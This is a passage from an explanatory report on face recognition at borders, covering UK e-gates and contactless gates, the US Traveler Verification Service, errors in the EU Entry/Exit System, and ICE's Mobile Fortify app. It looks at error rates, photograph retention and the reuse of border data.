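It makes sense to keep secret the threshold and anything else that would help an impostor choose the least strict airport. The case for withholding a single national rejection rate each year is weaker. Nearly everyone whom a gate rejects on their face is genuine, so the rate is a poor guide to how well the gates catch impostors. Somebody who knew which algorithm the gates used might try to estimate the threshold from the rate, but the estimate would be poor because lighting, cameras and passengers' behaviour also affect the rate.

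Small differences in this rate affect many people. With 58 million travellers a year, the gates would wrongly reject 58,000 people a year at the first attempt if the rate were 0.1%, 290,000 at the 0.5% assumed for the example airport, and more than a million at 2%. NIST's laboratory results are compatible with any of these rates, depending on the software and the threshold.

### After a rejection

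A gate can't refuse a traveller entry, only send them to the referrals officer. Border Force's operating mandate requires an officer who doubts a passenger's identity to examine them further, according to Tuckett (2026) in *An inspection of refusals and cancellations of permission to enter the UK*, which covers staffed desks as well as gates. Border Force may detain passengers during this examination.

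Border Force's waiting-time target does not measure how long a rejection delays a traveller. When Neal inspected the gates, the target was that 95% of European passengers should see an officer or reach a gate within 25 minutes of joining the queue. A traveller who queues for 20 minutes, fails the face check and then waits for the referrals officer is therefore counted as within the target, however long the second wait is. Neal also asked for average queueing times at the gates, but the Home Office had incomplete figures for several ports and none for Heathrow.

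Pressure to keep queues short affects the officer's check too. Border Force staff told Tuckett's inspectors that managers had pressed them to admit passengers they wanted to examine further. This pressure probably helps most travellers wrongly rejected by a gate, because the officer has a reason to clear them quickly. It would also help an impostor whom the gate had caught. But it delays the few travellers whom an officer still doubts. Tuckett found that cases took longer when managers gave priority to the queues, so some passengers spent longer in detention.

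### Whether a mismatch alone can keep someone out

Of the 59 million non-British arrivals in 2025, Border Force refused entry to 18,279 people who then left, or about one in 3,200. According to Tuckett, the three most common reasons, where officers had recorded one, were that the officer did not believe the person was a genuine visitor (53%), the person lacked a visa or similar permission (12%), or the person had no passport or acceptable identity document (9%).

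None of these reasons is a failed face comparison. An officer who decided that a traveller was using somebody else's passport might record the case under the third reason, but would be judging the person and the document. The gate's score would only have started the inquiry. A manager must also approve each refusal. Tuckett's inspectors checked 100 randomly chosen files and found the right level of approval in all of them.

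Tuckett found no evidence that Border Force was refusing people inappropriately, but his sample of 100 refusals could easily have missed a rare kind of mistake. Even if all 100 were sound, up to about 3% of all refusals, or roughly 550 people a year, could be unsound by the usual 95% confidence limit. The files were also in poor order, and the 18,279 refusals include stowaways and passengers who gave up and went home before an officer had decided. These figures contain no known case of someone refused entry on a face mismatch alone, but the Home Office doesn't record refusals well enough to rule it out.

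The gates probably reduce refusals overall, because people who use them don't have to explain why they have come. In 2019 the Home Office opened the gates to visitors from Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Its interim draft report a year later listed the consequences, including fewer refusals of these nationals and fewer referrals to counter-terrorism officers. Either officers had been stopping people without good reason, or the gates were letting in some people an officer would have stopped. Neal recommended that the Home Office find out which was true.

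### Who has trouble with the gates

The Home Office publishes no rejection rate, either overall or by ethnicity, age, sex or disability. It could calculate rates by age and sex without collecting anything new, because each passport chip contains the holder's date of birth, sex and nationality, which a gate could log with the result. Ethnicity isn't on the chip, so the Home Office would have to use nationality as a rough substitute or ask volunteers for their ethnicity.

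The 2021 upgrade of the gates introduced a new face recognition algorithm. In a draft equality assessment, the Home Office wrote that initial consultations with its own diversity team had satisfied it that the algorithm would not discriminate against disabled people. A consultation can reveal overlooked problems, but it can't show whether the software rejects some groups more often. Neal recommended that the Home Office regularly review and publish its equality assessments.

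Some passengers have trouble before the software compares anything. Airports and industry bodies told Neal about wheelchair users who couldn't fit through the gates, passport readers and cameras at the wrong height for short adults, and problems for blind passengers. The Home Office considered installing wider gates only when a port asked for them. Rejection figures leave out wheelchair users who have to go straight to a desk, so error rates could be equal for everyone who reaches the camera even if the gates serve disabled travellers badly.

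The government lowered the minimum age for using the gates from ten to eight in July 2026, as it announced in *8 and 9 year olds now eligible to use eGates*. A child's passport photograph can be several years old, and faces change quickly at that age, so young children may well fail the face check more often than adults. The Home Office wrote in an explanatory memorandum on eligibility for the gates that it had held no public consultation because the change would have no significant disproportionate impact on the public.

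### Breakdowns

Breakdowns send people to the desks whether or not their faces match. In the last three months of 2019, the Home Office recorded 1,084 service failures at the gates. Of these, 23 took down a whole installation, 17 took down at least half of one, and 1,044 affected less than half. If each of the smaller failures put one gate out of action, a typical gate failed about once every three weeks.

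Officers and managers gave Neal very different accounts of how much gate faults mattered. One officer thought the gates were down about 30% of the time, while the central data showed them available more than 99% of the time. Under-reporting may explain some of the gap, because a gate may count as working if nobody has reported a fault. Staff waited on hold for ten minutes or more to report one, and managers said officers tended to save up several faults and report them together.

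Neal raised concerns about further outages when his report came out in January 2022, according to UKAuthority's *Home Office plans two new IT systems for e-passport gates*. The gates were moving to a watchlist system that had already had trouble at staffed desks. The National Audit Office found that this system was available on only 54% of the days of its first live trial. A gate can't finish its checks without reaching the watchlist, even if its face comparison works.

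An MP later asked how many e-gate failures Border Force had recorded in each of the previous 12 months. The Home Office declined to give the figures but said the number of incidents was falling, according to its answer on the website Parallel Parliament.

### Impostors and swapped passports

The Home Office counts control breaches, in which a passenger gets through a gate in error, and gave Neal details of 60 since 2018. If the gates handled about 58 million people in each of the two years he charted, there was about one breach for every two million travellers. Most happened because a gate malfunctioned and the rest because of something passengers, officers or airport staff did, with no separate category for false matches.

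One officer told Neal's inspectors that, very rarely, a passenger got through on the passport of a relative travelling with them. Relatives often look alike, and they tend to pick up each other's passports. Impostors of this kind are also the most likely to be discovered, because the family soon notices the mix-up and staff may too, whereas someone who has bought a stolen passport has reason to keep quiet.

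The number of recorded breaches would be the same whether Britain's gates had let in dozens of impostors or almost none. If one traveller in 100,000 is an impostor, which is about the rate at which American officers have caught them, the gates would have faced 580 in 2019. At Frontex's recommended false match rate of one in 1,000, they would have accepted fewer than one of them if the impostors carried passports at random. If the impostors chose passports of people who looked like them, and the gates accepted one in ten (an invented figure), 58 would have got in.

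Neal heard reports that gates had admitted people wearing masks during the pandemic. The Home Office replied that it had not identified anyone who entered in error, but this doesn't show that there were no errors, because a gate that accepts an impostor doesn't detect the error. Neal warned that newer algorithms could reach the match threshold using only the area around the eyes.

*A re-inspection of ePassport gates* (Neal, 2024) found that the Home Office had still not delivered improvements it had accepted after the first inspection. Inspectors had watched the gates at three airports in May 2023. The monitoring officer is supposed to catch what the software misses. Border Force recommended that officers do this for no more than 30 minutes at a time, and for an hour at most, but staff told Neal that two or three hours was not uncommon.

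Border Force could learn more about false matches by sending staff through the gates with other people's passports. If 300 attempts all failed, the agency could be 95% confident only that the gates accept fewer than 1% of such impostors. To show a rate below one in 1,000 with the same confidence, it would need about 3,000 attempts without a single success. The staff would also have to carry passports of people who look like them, as real impostors do.

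### Gates that don't ask for a passport

The British government now intends to remove the passport from the check. *About Face*, by the British immigration lawyers' association ILPA, traces the plan from trials at seaports in late 2024 to a White Paper in May 2025, in which the government promised contactless travel through the e-gates. In October 2025 Border Force ran a three-week trial at Manchester Airport for British passport holders. Biometric Update's *UK completes passport-free border trial with biometric e-gates* reports that the gates matched travellers' faces with government databases, and that the head of Border Force, Phil Douglas, said this had "considerably reduced" processing times.

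The wider rollout of the UK's contactless e-gates had begun by early October 2026, according to Euronews' *What travellers need to know about the UK's new contactless e-gates* (2026). Burt (2026), in *Amadeus confirmed as supplier for UK contactless biometric border gates*, reports that Amadeus's first gates are working at East Midlands Airport and that the technology will spread across the country by early 2027. According to the government's travel guide, the service is already available at participating airports to every nationality that may use the e-gates. Britain isn't the first country to try this. Gill (2024), in *UK set to trial new facial recognition technology at airports*, outlined a document-free arrival process in Australia, where the e-gates are called SmartGates.

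If a traveller shows no passport and nothing else, such as a phone or a boarding pass, supplies her name, the gate has to find it by searching stored photographs, which is identification. The Home Office uses the same language for identification and verification. Its *Response to the ICIBI's report on ePassport gates (accessible version)* (2022) described the old gates as automated verification, and in July 2026 the department said that the contactless technology would "verify someone's identity".

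The size of the gallery matters most, but it is missing from these public descriptions. Border Force might search only for the passengers due on the flights that have just landed, a manifest gallery like the one at the New York boarding gate. On NIST's simulated flights, a false match rate of about one in 1.4 million kept false positives rare. A gallery of 50 million passport holders would need a rate of about one in 170 billion to keep them as rare. At that rate, the software would probably fail to match a great many genuine travellers, so a small gallery is more likely. Either way, the government has to hold the photographs centrally, as it already does for British citizens. Trained Home Office staff can search passport photographs by face.

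Removing the passport also changes the consequences of a mistake. A chip gate reads the traveller's name from her passport, so it checks the right name against the watchlist even if it misjudges her face. A gate that doesn't use passports gets the name from the face search. If the software matches her to another passenger, it will check that passenger's name, apply that passenger's permission to enter and record that passenger's arrival. She might be stopped over that passenger's alert, or walk through without noticing the error.

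Gates that didn't ask for a passport would also have benefits. Chips that won't read and passports placed badly on the reader would no longer delay anyone, and a stolen passport would be little use to an impostor. Travellers who prefer an officer could still see one, as long as the staffed desks stay open.

Critics are more worried about the photographs and records than about errors. The Telegraph's comment article *Facial recognition at airports might sound convenient for travellers* warns that such gates could let the government collect travel and biometric data on people throughout their lives, though the extent would depend on what it decides to store and for how long. The article also argues that travellers lose some control when they no longer hand over a passport. The Home Office's guidance, *Retention and usage of biometric information* (2023), doesn't settle the question of storage.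 It doesn't cover photographs that people supply only for a British passport application, and the 2023 version dropped its reference to e-gates.

The Manchester trial used the existing gates, so an agency can turn one-to-one gates into one-to-many gates by changing the software and the source of the photographs. Travellers would see much the same barrier and camera. If British law limited border gates to verification, the limit would have to cover what the software does, because an agency could change the software without new equipment. Under point 7(d) of the EU AI Act, a one-to-many search at the border would be high-risk, and the exception for verifying travel documents would be hard to invoke when the traveller presents none.

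Tuckett found that Border Force was preparing extensively for the contactless border but had not decided how it would work, including whether passengers would still need to speak to an officer. He recommended in June 2026 that it speed up that work. By October the gates at East Midlands were open.

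## Operating records of systems that search stored photos

Britain has only begun to open gates that don't require a passport, but officers at American airports already look up arriving travellers by face. The US border agency estimates that its software recognises at least 98% of travellers and rarely mistakes one person for another. The better-documented harm comes from Europe's Entry/Exit System, which missed some visitors' departures and then counted those visitors as overstayers. Wrong face matches had little to do with this.

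### From a passenger list to a gallery

The American Traveler Verification Service (TVS) uses the passenger list that an airline sends in advance to collect photographs the government already has of each person on it. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens Upon Entry to and Departure* (2025), the rule under which the system now operates, lists the sources as passports, visas, immigration applications, earlier border inspections and other dealings with the government. The service converts the photographs into templates and keeps them in a cloud database until the passengers turn up.

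At the departure gate, a camera that often belongs to the airline or airport sends a live photograph to the service, which searches the flight's gallery. The airline receives "match" or "no match" and a code linked to the booking. It must delete its copy of the photograph immediately.

On arrival, officers used to open a traveller's record by scanning the passport. Under the process the agency calls Simplified Arrival, a face match opens the record, and the officer can start asking questions without scanning anything. The agency builds the galleries for these searches from the passenger lists of the day's incoming flights and ships. If a gallery includes everybody due at a large airport that day, its size could be closer to the 42,000 people in NIST's simulated checkpoint than to the 420 in its simulated flights. NIST's error rates were often three times higher for the larger group.

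Pedestrians at a land border aren't on any passenger list, so the same service compares each traveller one-to-one with the photograph in her travel document when it can. In one passage of the rule, the agency reserves the option of building a local gallery of non-citizens who often cross at a particular place, but in another it says it doesn't create galleries for the land environment. This matters because a gallery of regular crossers would hold people who might come on any day, so the agency would have no obvious moment to delete it.

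### Why the agency calls a search "verification"

The agency writes that if the software finds a traveller in the gallery, "the traveler's identity has been verified". It never argues for this use of the word, but its reasons can be inferred. The passenger list already names everyone who should be there, so a match confirms that the person at the camera is one of them. Federal regulations also require airlines to check that a passenger is the person to whom the travel document was issued, and the agency presents the face search as a better way to do this existing check. On this view, the search counts as verification because of its purpose, however many faces are searched.

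That description is fair for errors, because a small gallery with a strict threshold behaves much like a one-to-one check, as the arithmetic for a 420-passenger flight showed. It is a poor description of who supplies the information. A traveller at an e-gate hands over a name and a photograph for the machine to confirm, while a traveller at an American arrivals desk hands over nothing, and the search finds her name using photographs the government already had. That would count as identification under the EU's AI Act. An American law that limited border agencies to "verification" without defining the word might not restrict the system at all.

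### Who has to be photographed

The rule took effect on 26 December 2025. Until then, the department could collect biometrics from departing travellers only in pilot programmes at no more than 15 air and sea ports, and it exempted children under 14, people over 79 and several other groups. It may now require a photograph from any non-citizen of any age, including permanent residents, on entry and on departure from anywhere in the country. The old exemptions now apply only to fingerprints and other biometrics.

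A non-citizen who refuses to be photographed can be found inadmissible or in breach of the terms of her status. A camera failure does not count as a refusal. The agency expects to cover all commercial airports and seaports, for both arrivals and departures, within three to five years.

The most striking addition is children. The department wants their photographs partly so that it can link a person's immigration records from childhood to adulthood and screen for criminal history or terrorist links throughout their life. It says this will also help combat child trafficking, though one commenter objected that it had offered no data to support the claim. This is tracking in the sense used here, and the stated aim goes far beyond checking a child's identity at boarding.

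The department received 320 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule without substantive changes. It estimates the net cost at about $70 million a year. That estimate excludes the gain in security and the loss of privacy, the two main points of dispute, because the agency couldn't quantify either.

US citizens can decline to be photographed by asking the gate agent or officer for an alternative, and somebody then checks their passport by hand. U.S. Customs and Border Protection concedes that this hasn't always gone smoothly. Some citizens say they were sent to secondary inspection, or told they couldn't board, because they declined. The agency also concedes that some locations lacked adequate signs or leaflets, so travellers there may not have known they could decline. Declining avoids only the live photograph. The agency builds its gallery before boarding starts,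 so a citizen's passport photograph is probably already in it when she reaches the gate.

### Twelve hours or seventy-five years

How long the government keeps a photograph depends mostly on whose it is.

| Photograph | How long it is kept |
|---|---|
| Live photograph of a US citizen | Until the agency confirms citizenship, and at most 12 hours |
| Live photograph of a non-citizen, in the agency's own cloud | Up to 14 days |
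| The same photograph after transfer to IDENT, the department's biometric database | Up to 75 years for certain records |
| Live photograph of a US citizen enrolled in Global Entry, a trusted-traveller scheme | Also transferred to IDENT |
| Gallery photographs for air and sea travellers, in the matching service | At most 12 hours after entry or departure |

The government can use the same camera, software and gallery to check a US citizen and a foreigner in the same queue. It deletes the citizen's photograph by the next day but may keep the foreigner's for the rest of that person's life. The search doesn't require long retention, since the agency runs it on citizens every day without keeping their photographs for long. A dual national who travels on her foreign passport is subject to the longer retention period unless she can show that she is American.

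One commenter asked whether the department could delete the biometric data and keep only a record of the crossing. The department replied that it couldn't, because federal statutes require a system that compares biometric data and records arrivals and departures. That is a good reason to compare faces at the gate, but a weaker one to keep the photographs for decades. To justify keeping them, the department cites a separate need to hold the biometrics of people of interest to immigration and law enforcement authorities.

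The galleries are deleted promptly, which protects passengers if someone breaks into the matching service. But the source photographs stay in the passport, visa and immigration files, which will be used to build the next gallery.

### What "98 percent" covers

The agency requires the system to recognise at least 97% of the travellers it covers and to accept the wrong person for no more than 0.1%. The agency estimates that the system recognises at least 98% and wrongly accepts 0.02%.

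On a flight of 420 people, a 98% match rate would leave about eight passengers for a manual check. The best algorithm in NIST's simulation missed about one passenger every two flights, so most of those checks probably have causes that a better algorithm wouldn't fix. One cause is that the gallery has no photograph of the passenger, which the agency says can happen with first-time visitors who don't need a visa, travellers on military orders and people whose details were wrong on the airline's list.

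It isn't clear how the agency counts people whom the camera never photographed. A commenter calculated a failure rate by subtracting the recognition rate from 100%. The agency replied, quoting NIST, that this was naive because it assumes every traveller was photographed. That is technically sound, but a passenger whom the camera misses also needs a manual check.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found this problem in 2020. The system beat its accuracy goals in operational testing but missed its goal of photographing 97% of passengers, because airlines didn't consistently photograph every passenger. A match rate calculated only from the photographs taken would not have shown this shortfall.

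The false acceptance rate, an estimated 0.02%, is even harder to interpret. If it is a share of all travellers, the system accepts the wrong person for about 20 in every 100,000, or once in every 12 flights of 420 passengers. If it is a share of attempts by people who shouldn't match, false acceptances are much rarer. The agency states its limit as a share of travellers, which suggests the first reading.

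The agency reports that age, sex and nationality have no measurable effect on match rates. It used chi-squared tests, which check whether a gap between groups is larger than chance would produce, and substituted citizenship for race, which it doesn't record. These tests cover failures to recognise genuine travellers, whereas the large differences in NIST's tests were in false matches. On false matches, the agency mainly points out that some developers' search algorithms had no detectable differences and that its own supplier ranks among the top five in most of NIST's categories. That is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how often the system in use confuses, for example, two West African women on the same flight.

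### When the software finds no match

When the system doesn't recognise a traveller, the consequences are as mild as the term "verification" suggests. On arrival in the United States, she shows her passport to the officer, who can also take her fingerprints at the booth. At departure, airline staff look at her passport and boarding pass.

When a search fails at departure, the service also immediately notifies the agency's outbound enforcement officers on their phones, and they may come to the gate, ask questions and take fingerprints. Before the cameras arrived, these officers used the passenger list to decide which flights to visit. Now a badly lit photograph or a misspelled surname can also draw their attention. U.S. Customs and Border Protection writes that it is aware of travellers who were improperly delayed or suffered other consequences because of a mismatch, but it doesn't count them.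 It adds that officers use all the information available and that a face comparison alone never decides whether someone may enter.

The exit search also finds people who aren't its targets. During the pilots, the agency documented hundreds of departing travellers who had never been formally admitted to the country. Supporters will see this as the system working. For travellers, the boarding check also serves as immigration enforcement, whether the software compares their faces with one photograph or 420.

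Biometrics can also spare people trouble. The agency notes that dozens of people may share a name and date of birth, so checks on names alone produce many false hits. A traveller who is repeatedly stopped because of a namesake has good reason to prefer a system that checks her face or fingerprints. This benefit is the strongest argument for identification from the traveller's point of view, and a rule against searching would reduce it.

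A missing departure record suggests that a visitor has overstayed. The department estimated that 853,955 people who should have left in the 2022 fiscal year overstayed, or 3.67% of visitors by air and sea, which implies about 23 million expected departures. If the government had failed to record one departure in 200 (an invented rate), about 116,000 of the suspected overstayers, or roughly one in seven, would have left on time.

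In the American system, a failed face check doesn't have to mean a missing exit record. When the cameras fail, the airline boards passengers by hand, and the government still gets a record of the departure from their details, but without biometric confirmation.

### Auditors and a stolen file

Airlines promise not to keep the photographs, but GAO found in 2020 that the agency had audited only one of its more than 20 airline partners. The agency accepted GAO's recommendations and says it has addressed all of them. By January 2024 it had carried out 14 assessments of how its partners handle the data, using interviews, security scans and simulated attacks, and had not found any partner keeping photographs. This is a real improvement, but 14 assessments can't have covered even all the airlines that were taking part in 2020.

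In a 2019 pilot of face recognition at a land border, a subcontractor copied travellers' images to its own network without permission, and hackers stole them. The department's inspector general examined the breach and put the number of images at about 184,000. The breach, which involved no boarding gate or wrong match, was possible because someone other than the traveller held the photographs. Europe's data protection board had this risk in mind when it objected to central storage at airports.

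### Europe verifies first and searches second

The EU's Entry/Exit System (EES) replaces passport stamps for short-stay visitors from outside the EU. Twenty-nine European countries began phasing it in on 12 October 2025, and it has been fully deployed since 10 April 2026. It keeps one central file on each visitor and adds a record at each entry and exit, whereas the American service builds a gallery for each flight.

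Regulation (EU) 2017/2226, which set up the system, makes the type of check depend on whether the visitor already has a file.

When a visitor returns, the system uses her passport details to find her file, then compares her live face or fingerprints with those stored in it. This is one-to-one verification against a central file, and its classification under the AI Act's draft guidelines is unclear. If either the face or the fingerprints don't match, officers can try the other.

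On a first visit, the border guard has no file to call up. Before the system opens one, the guard can search all its records with the visitor's fingerprints, alone or combined with her face, to find out whether she has registered before under another identity. Most visitors were new to the system during its first year, so the law allowed this search for a large share of the people the system processed.

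The same search is available when verification fails or an officer doubts who the traveller is. A false non-match at an EES desk can therefore move an honest visitor from verification, the milder check, to identification. If the face comparison wrongly rejects 0.5% of 100,000 returning visitors, as at the example airport, 500 people would go on to fingerprints, which should settle nearly all the cases. In NIST tests from 2004 that the American rule cites, the best system was right 99.9% of the time with four or more fingers, at a false positive rate of 0.01%.

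Verification and identification are thus two stages of one procedure here, and a legal ban on identification would have drawbacks. An impostor refused under one name could return with a new passport and get a new file that doesn't show the refusal. Honest visitors could also end up with several files, which has already caused problems.

### Nearly a million people without fingerprints

eu-LISA (2026), the EU agency that runs the system, has published figures for January to March 2026, when many crossing points weren't yet using it. Border guards recorded 19,985 refusals of entry in the system, revoked 665 permissions to stay and extended 11,885.

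The law doesn't require the agency to publish biometric error rates each quarter, and the report contains none. It also omits the number of crossings, which is needed to calculate a refusal rate, and the number of people caught using someone else's identity. Its chart of refusals has twelve grounds, from an unjustified purpose of travel to an alert in the Schengen Information System. Two cover people who refused to provide biometric data, but none covers a failed comparison, so a traveller turned away after a mismatch would appear under another ground, such as a false travel document. British refusal records have the same gap.

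The report's only biometric figure is the number of fingerprint exemptions, which was 978,940 in three months. These covered children under 12 and people who physically can't be fingerprinted. eu-LISA doesn't separate the two groups, though children must account for most of the exemptions. The face is the only biometric the system has for these travellers, so if a seven-year-old no longer resembles a photograph taken two years earlier, the guard has to rely on the passport and the family.

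The agency published no figures on overstayers in the report. The system has a calculator that adds up how long each visitor has stayed, but its results were unreliable during the gradual introduction, which ended on 9 April 2026, because not every crossing point recorded entries and exits. The incomplete records would make some people who had gone home appear to have overstayed, and an EU regulation told authorities to disregard the calculator's results during that period.

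### The novelist who never left Portugal

The British author Jojo Moyes flew to Portugal in May 2026 and went home, then spent five days in France in October. As she was leaving through Marseille airport, a border guard told her that she had overstayed, according to Pasola's *Flawed EU border checks threaten author Jojo Moyes with two-year travel ban*, published by the consumer organisation Which? on 10 November.

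British visitors may spend 90 days in any 180 in the Schengen area, and Moyes had spent 23 in the previous six months. But the system had no proper record of her exit from Portugal, so it went on counting after she was back in Britain and would have reached 90 days by about August. A senior officer at Marseille warned her not to come back until she had sorted it out, or she would face a €10,000 fine and a two-year ban. She had evidently entered France five days earlier with the same faulty record, without being stopped.

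Nothing in her account suggests that the software matched her face incorrectly. It linked her to the correct file, but the information in the file was wrong. More accurate matching would only have linked her to the faulty record more reliably. Limiting the border to one-to-one checks would not have helped either, because returning visitors normally get that kind of check.

Under the old system, Portuguese border guards would have stamped her passport as she left, and she could have shown the stamp to the guard in Marseille. The new system has largely eliminated stamps, so the only official record of her departure was the one that failed.

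Frommer's' *Europe's New Entry/Exit System Could Ban and Fine You* reports that the traveller hired an immigration lawyer. Portuguese officials told Which? that, to amend her data, they needed a copy of her passport certified by a lawyer and proof that she had left, such as boarding cards. Meeting these requirements would have been harder for someone who had used a boarding pass on her phone and since deleted the app, or who couldn't afford a lawyer.

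### How a departure goes missing

The full launch in April led to long queues, and some passengers missed flights over the summer. The EU let airports suspend the system when queues grew too long and register travellers in an older one instead. Pasola suggests this may explain the missing exits, if the old system didn't pass its records to the new one. A traveller registered on arrival in the new system and on departure in the old one would then appear to have stayed.

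That mechanism is plausible, but nobody has shown that it caused Moyes's problem, and it doesn't fit every case that readers reported to Which?:

- An elderly couple left through Bilbao airport, and the system didn't record it. Their days ran down after they had gone home. Their daughter or son described them as "utterly terrified", and they have decided not to travel to Europe again.
- Border guards between Serbia and Romania held a traveller for two hours because the system had no record of the person's entry through the Channel Tunnel, where French checks take place at Folkestone. Here the missing record was an arrival.
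- At Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, e-gates rejected a man who had entered the Schengen area several times that year. An immigration officer told him that he had "multiple EES accounts" and that the gates didn't know which one to consult.

The Schiphol case shows that verification can fail in a way error rates don't capture. A one-to-one check needs a single stored record to compare with. If the officer's explanation was right, the gates would have turned the man away however well they compared faces. A proper search at his second registration should have found his first file, so more use of identification would probably have caused him less trouble.

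The number of people affected is unknown. Pasola reports dozens of complaints from readers. The title of Euronews' *EES errors could see thousands of travellers incorrectly flagged as overstayers* (2026) puts the possible number in the thousands. On 2 December, Rowland (2026), in *We've been wrongly flagged in France as 90-day EES overstayers*, described other Britons who faced fines and entry bans over incorrect records. People who complain to a consumer organisation aren't a random sample, and most of those wrongly listed may not find out until their next trip, so the dozens of complaints are best read as a minimum.

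These reports also describe threats more often than penalties. Moyes received a warning, and it is unclear whether a court would have upheld a fine against someone holding a boarding card. But a faulty record can keep people at home even without a penalty, as happened to the elderly couple who had left through Bilbao.

### Gibraltar's wrong entries

A different fault affected residents of Gibraltar, who are exempt from registration. *Government issues technical notice to gauge how many people have been wrongly* (GBC, 2026) reported in September that the territory's government had discovered Schengen border authorities were registering some of them anyway after 15 July. *Gibraltar residents forced into EES border queues at Spanish entry points* (Finch, 2026) names Málaga and Barcelona airports and the ferry ports of Santander and Bilbao. Some officers admitted they weren't sure of the rules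 and looked them up on their phones.

By mid-October the government had received about 500 emails about registration in the EES. It knew of more than 70 residents who had asked to be removed from the system, and many of those registered appeared to have used up their 90 days, according to GBC's *Government receives around 500 e-mails regarding registration on EU EES* (2026). A month later the count had reached 895, in a territory of about 40,000 people. The government told its parliament that it was working with the European Commission and other agencies on a coordinated plan to delete the entries, according to GBC's *895 reports of incorrect EES registrations received by Government* (2026).

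These emails are the nearest thing to an official count of wrong EES records, though they aren't confirmed errors and one person may have written twice. A small government collected them by asking its residents to write in. The officers had photographed the right people accurately but shouldn't have registered them at all.

The easiest remedy for missing exit records is already in the law's rules for the launch period. If a country suspends the system, the authorities could disregard the calculator for anyone who may have crossed there during the suspension, as they had to until April. A guard would then need evidence other than a missing exit before accusing anyone of overstaying. Some real overstayers would escape notice, but visitors would not be presumed to have overstayed just because the system failed to record their departure.

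Under the 2017 regulation, the system normally keeps a visitor's records for three years after she leaves. If it has no record of her exit, it keeps them for five years after her permitted stay ends. A visitor whose departure the system missed therefore stays on file for longer and is under suspicion, unless someone corrects the record.

### Walking through in Singapore and Dubai

Singapore and Dubai have gone further in clearing travellers without documents, and their authorities mostly report how fast clearance is. Singapore's Immigration and Checkpoints Authority introduced passport-free clearance at all four terminals of Changi Airport in 2024, using travellers' faces and irises. Residents can use it when they arrive and when they leave, and foreign visitors when they leave. The authority said the average clearance time fell from 25 seconds to 10, and that about 1.5 million travellers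 had used the lanes by mid-October 2024.

Saving 15 seconds for each of 1.5 million people adds up to 6,250 hours. If the lanes had failed for 1% of them (an invented figure) and each of those people had lost five minutes, they would have lost 1,250 hours in total. Travellers as a whole would still have saved much more time than they lost, but 15,000 people would have been delayed so that the others could save 15 seconds each. An average clearance time doesn't show how many people were delayed or who they were.

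Dubai's immigration directorate opened a "smart tunnel" in 2018, in which registered passengers walk past cameras and clear passport control in about 15 seconds. In 2025 it added a corridor that takes up to ten people at once. Such a corridor must keep each match linked to the right person as passengers move through it, which an e-gate never has to do. If two passengers change places at the wrong moment, the software could recognise both faces correctly and still record the wrong person as cleared.

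## Border face data put to other uses

Photographs that a government collects for passports, visas and border checks can later be used by agencies with no role at the border. American immigration agents now search them by phone on city streets, British police search passport photographs, and EU law gives police access to the Entry/Exit System. These uses depended mainly on stored photographs, which would still have existed if border gates had been limited to one-to-one checks. But the American agents also relied on the airport's one-to-many system to run the searches.

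### From the boarding gate to the street

Congress called for a biometric entry and exit system to record non-citizens as they arrived and left. This led to the Traveler Verification Service, which looks up boarding passengers by face, after years of pilots, rulemaking and privacy reviews. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet* reports that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) acknowledged that the data were sensitive and added safeguards.

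In February 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) considered a new use for the Traveler Verification Service in a privacy threshold analysis, a short form officials use to decide whether a system needs a fuller privacy review. The form covered Mobile Fortify, a phone app for CBP and for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country. According to the summary in Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, an agent photographs a person and the app sends the picture to the service. If the service finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingertips, and the app compares the prints with IDENT, the department's biometric database.

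The app uses the airport's matching service under very different rules:

| | Boarding gate | Mobile Fortify |
|---|---|---|
| Who is photographed | Passengers on a flight | Anyone agents encounter, and that person's associates |
| Faces searched | Usually a few hundred | Hundreds of millions |
| Can a US citizen decline? | Yes | No |
| How long a US citizen's new photograph is kept | At most 12 hours | 15 years |
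| What follows if there is no match | Staff check the passport | The agent can take fingerprints |

No new statute or public rule authorised the change. Officials relied on privacy documents written for older systems. In November 2025 the *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify FRT* (2025), from the privacy organisation EPIC and its allies, objected that ICE had not done a privacy impact assessment specifically for the app, although the form stated that the app required one.

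At about the same time, DHS also removed a general safeguard, a 2023 directive that required bias tests and oversight by the privacy and civil rights offices and let citizens opt out of uses outside law enforcement. According to the later lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago, the department rescinded it on or before 14 February 2025. The opt-out would not have helped people whom agents scanned for law enforcement, but the bias tests and oversight would have applied.

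The public learned of the app on 26 June 2025, when the news site 404 Media reported a leaked email in which ICE told its deportation staff to use it on "people whose identity ICE officers do not know". In October the site reported that agents were scanning people in the street. It also obtained the privacy form through a freedom of information request, and its article *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* revealed the 15-year retention period and that people had no right to refuse a scan.

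The leaked instruction plainly describes identification, but 404 Media reports that ICE uses the app to "verify" a person's identity, the same word CBP uses for its boarding search.

### How many faces the app searches

Published figures for the app's database differ because they count different things. In July 2025, 404 Media reported 200 million images. Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* reports more than 250 million DHS and visa records for a related app, all held in parts of the Traveler Verification Service. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) counts the 1.2 billion face images in all the government databases the app draws on. One person can have many images, so none of these figures is a number of people.

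The service CBP presented to travellers as a way to search one flight's passengers also gives access to a very large permanent collection. Some of its photographs come from people who signed up for shorter queues. Just Futures Law's *Mobile Fortify* (2026), an advisory by a legal advocacy group, lists pictures from trusted-traveller programmes such as Global Entry among those the app apparently searches.

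False matches are hard to avoid in a gallery this large. If the software compared a face separately with 250 million others at a false match rate of one in a million, an average search would return about 250 wrong people. A threshold strict enough to prevent this would miss many people who are in the gallery, especially when the photo was taken on the street with the person's head turned and the light behind them.

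### The department's reasons

According to DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, its public list of AI systems, officers in the field often have little information about a person and must search several unconnected systems to learn more. DHS says the app is faster because it does this in one step, and that it supports immigration enforcement, authorised investigations and the protection of victims. When 404 Media asked about street scans, the department said it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods".

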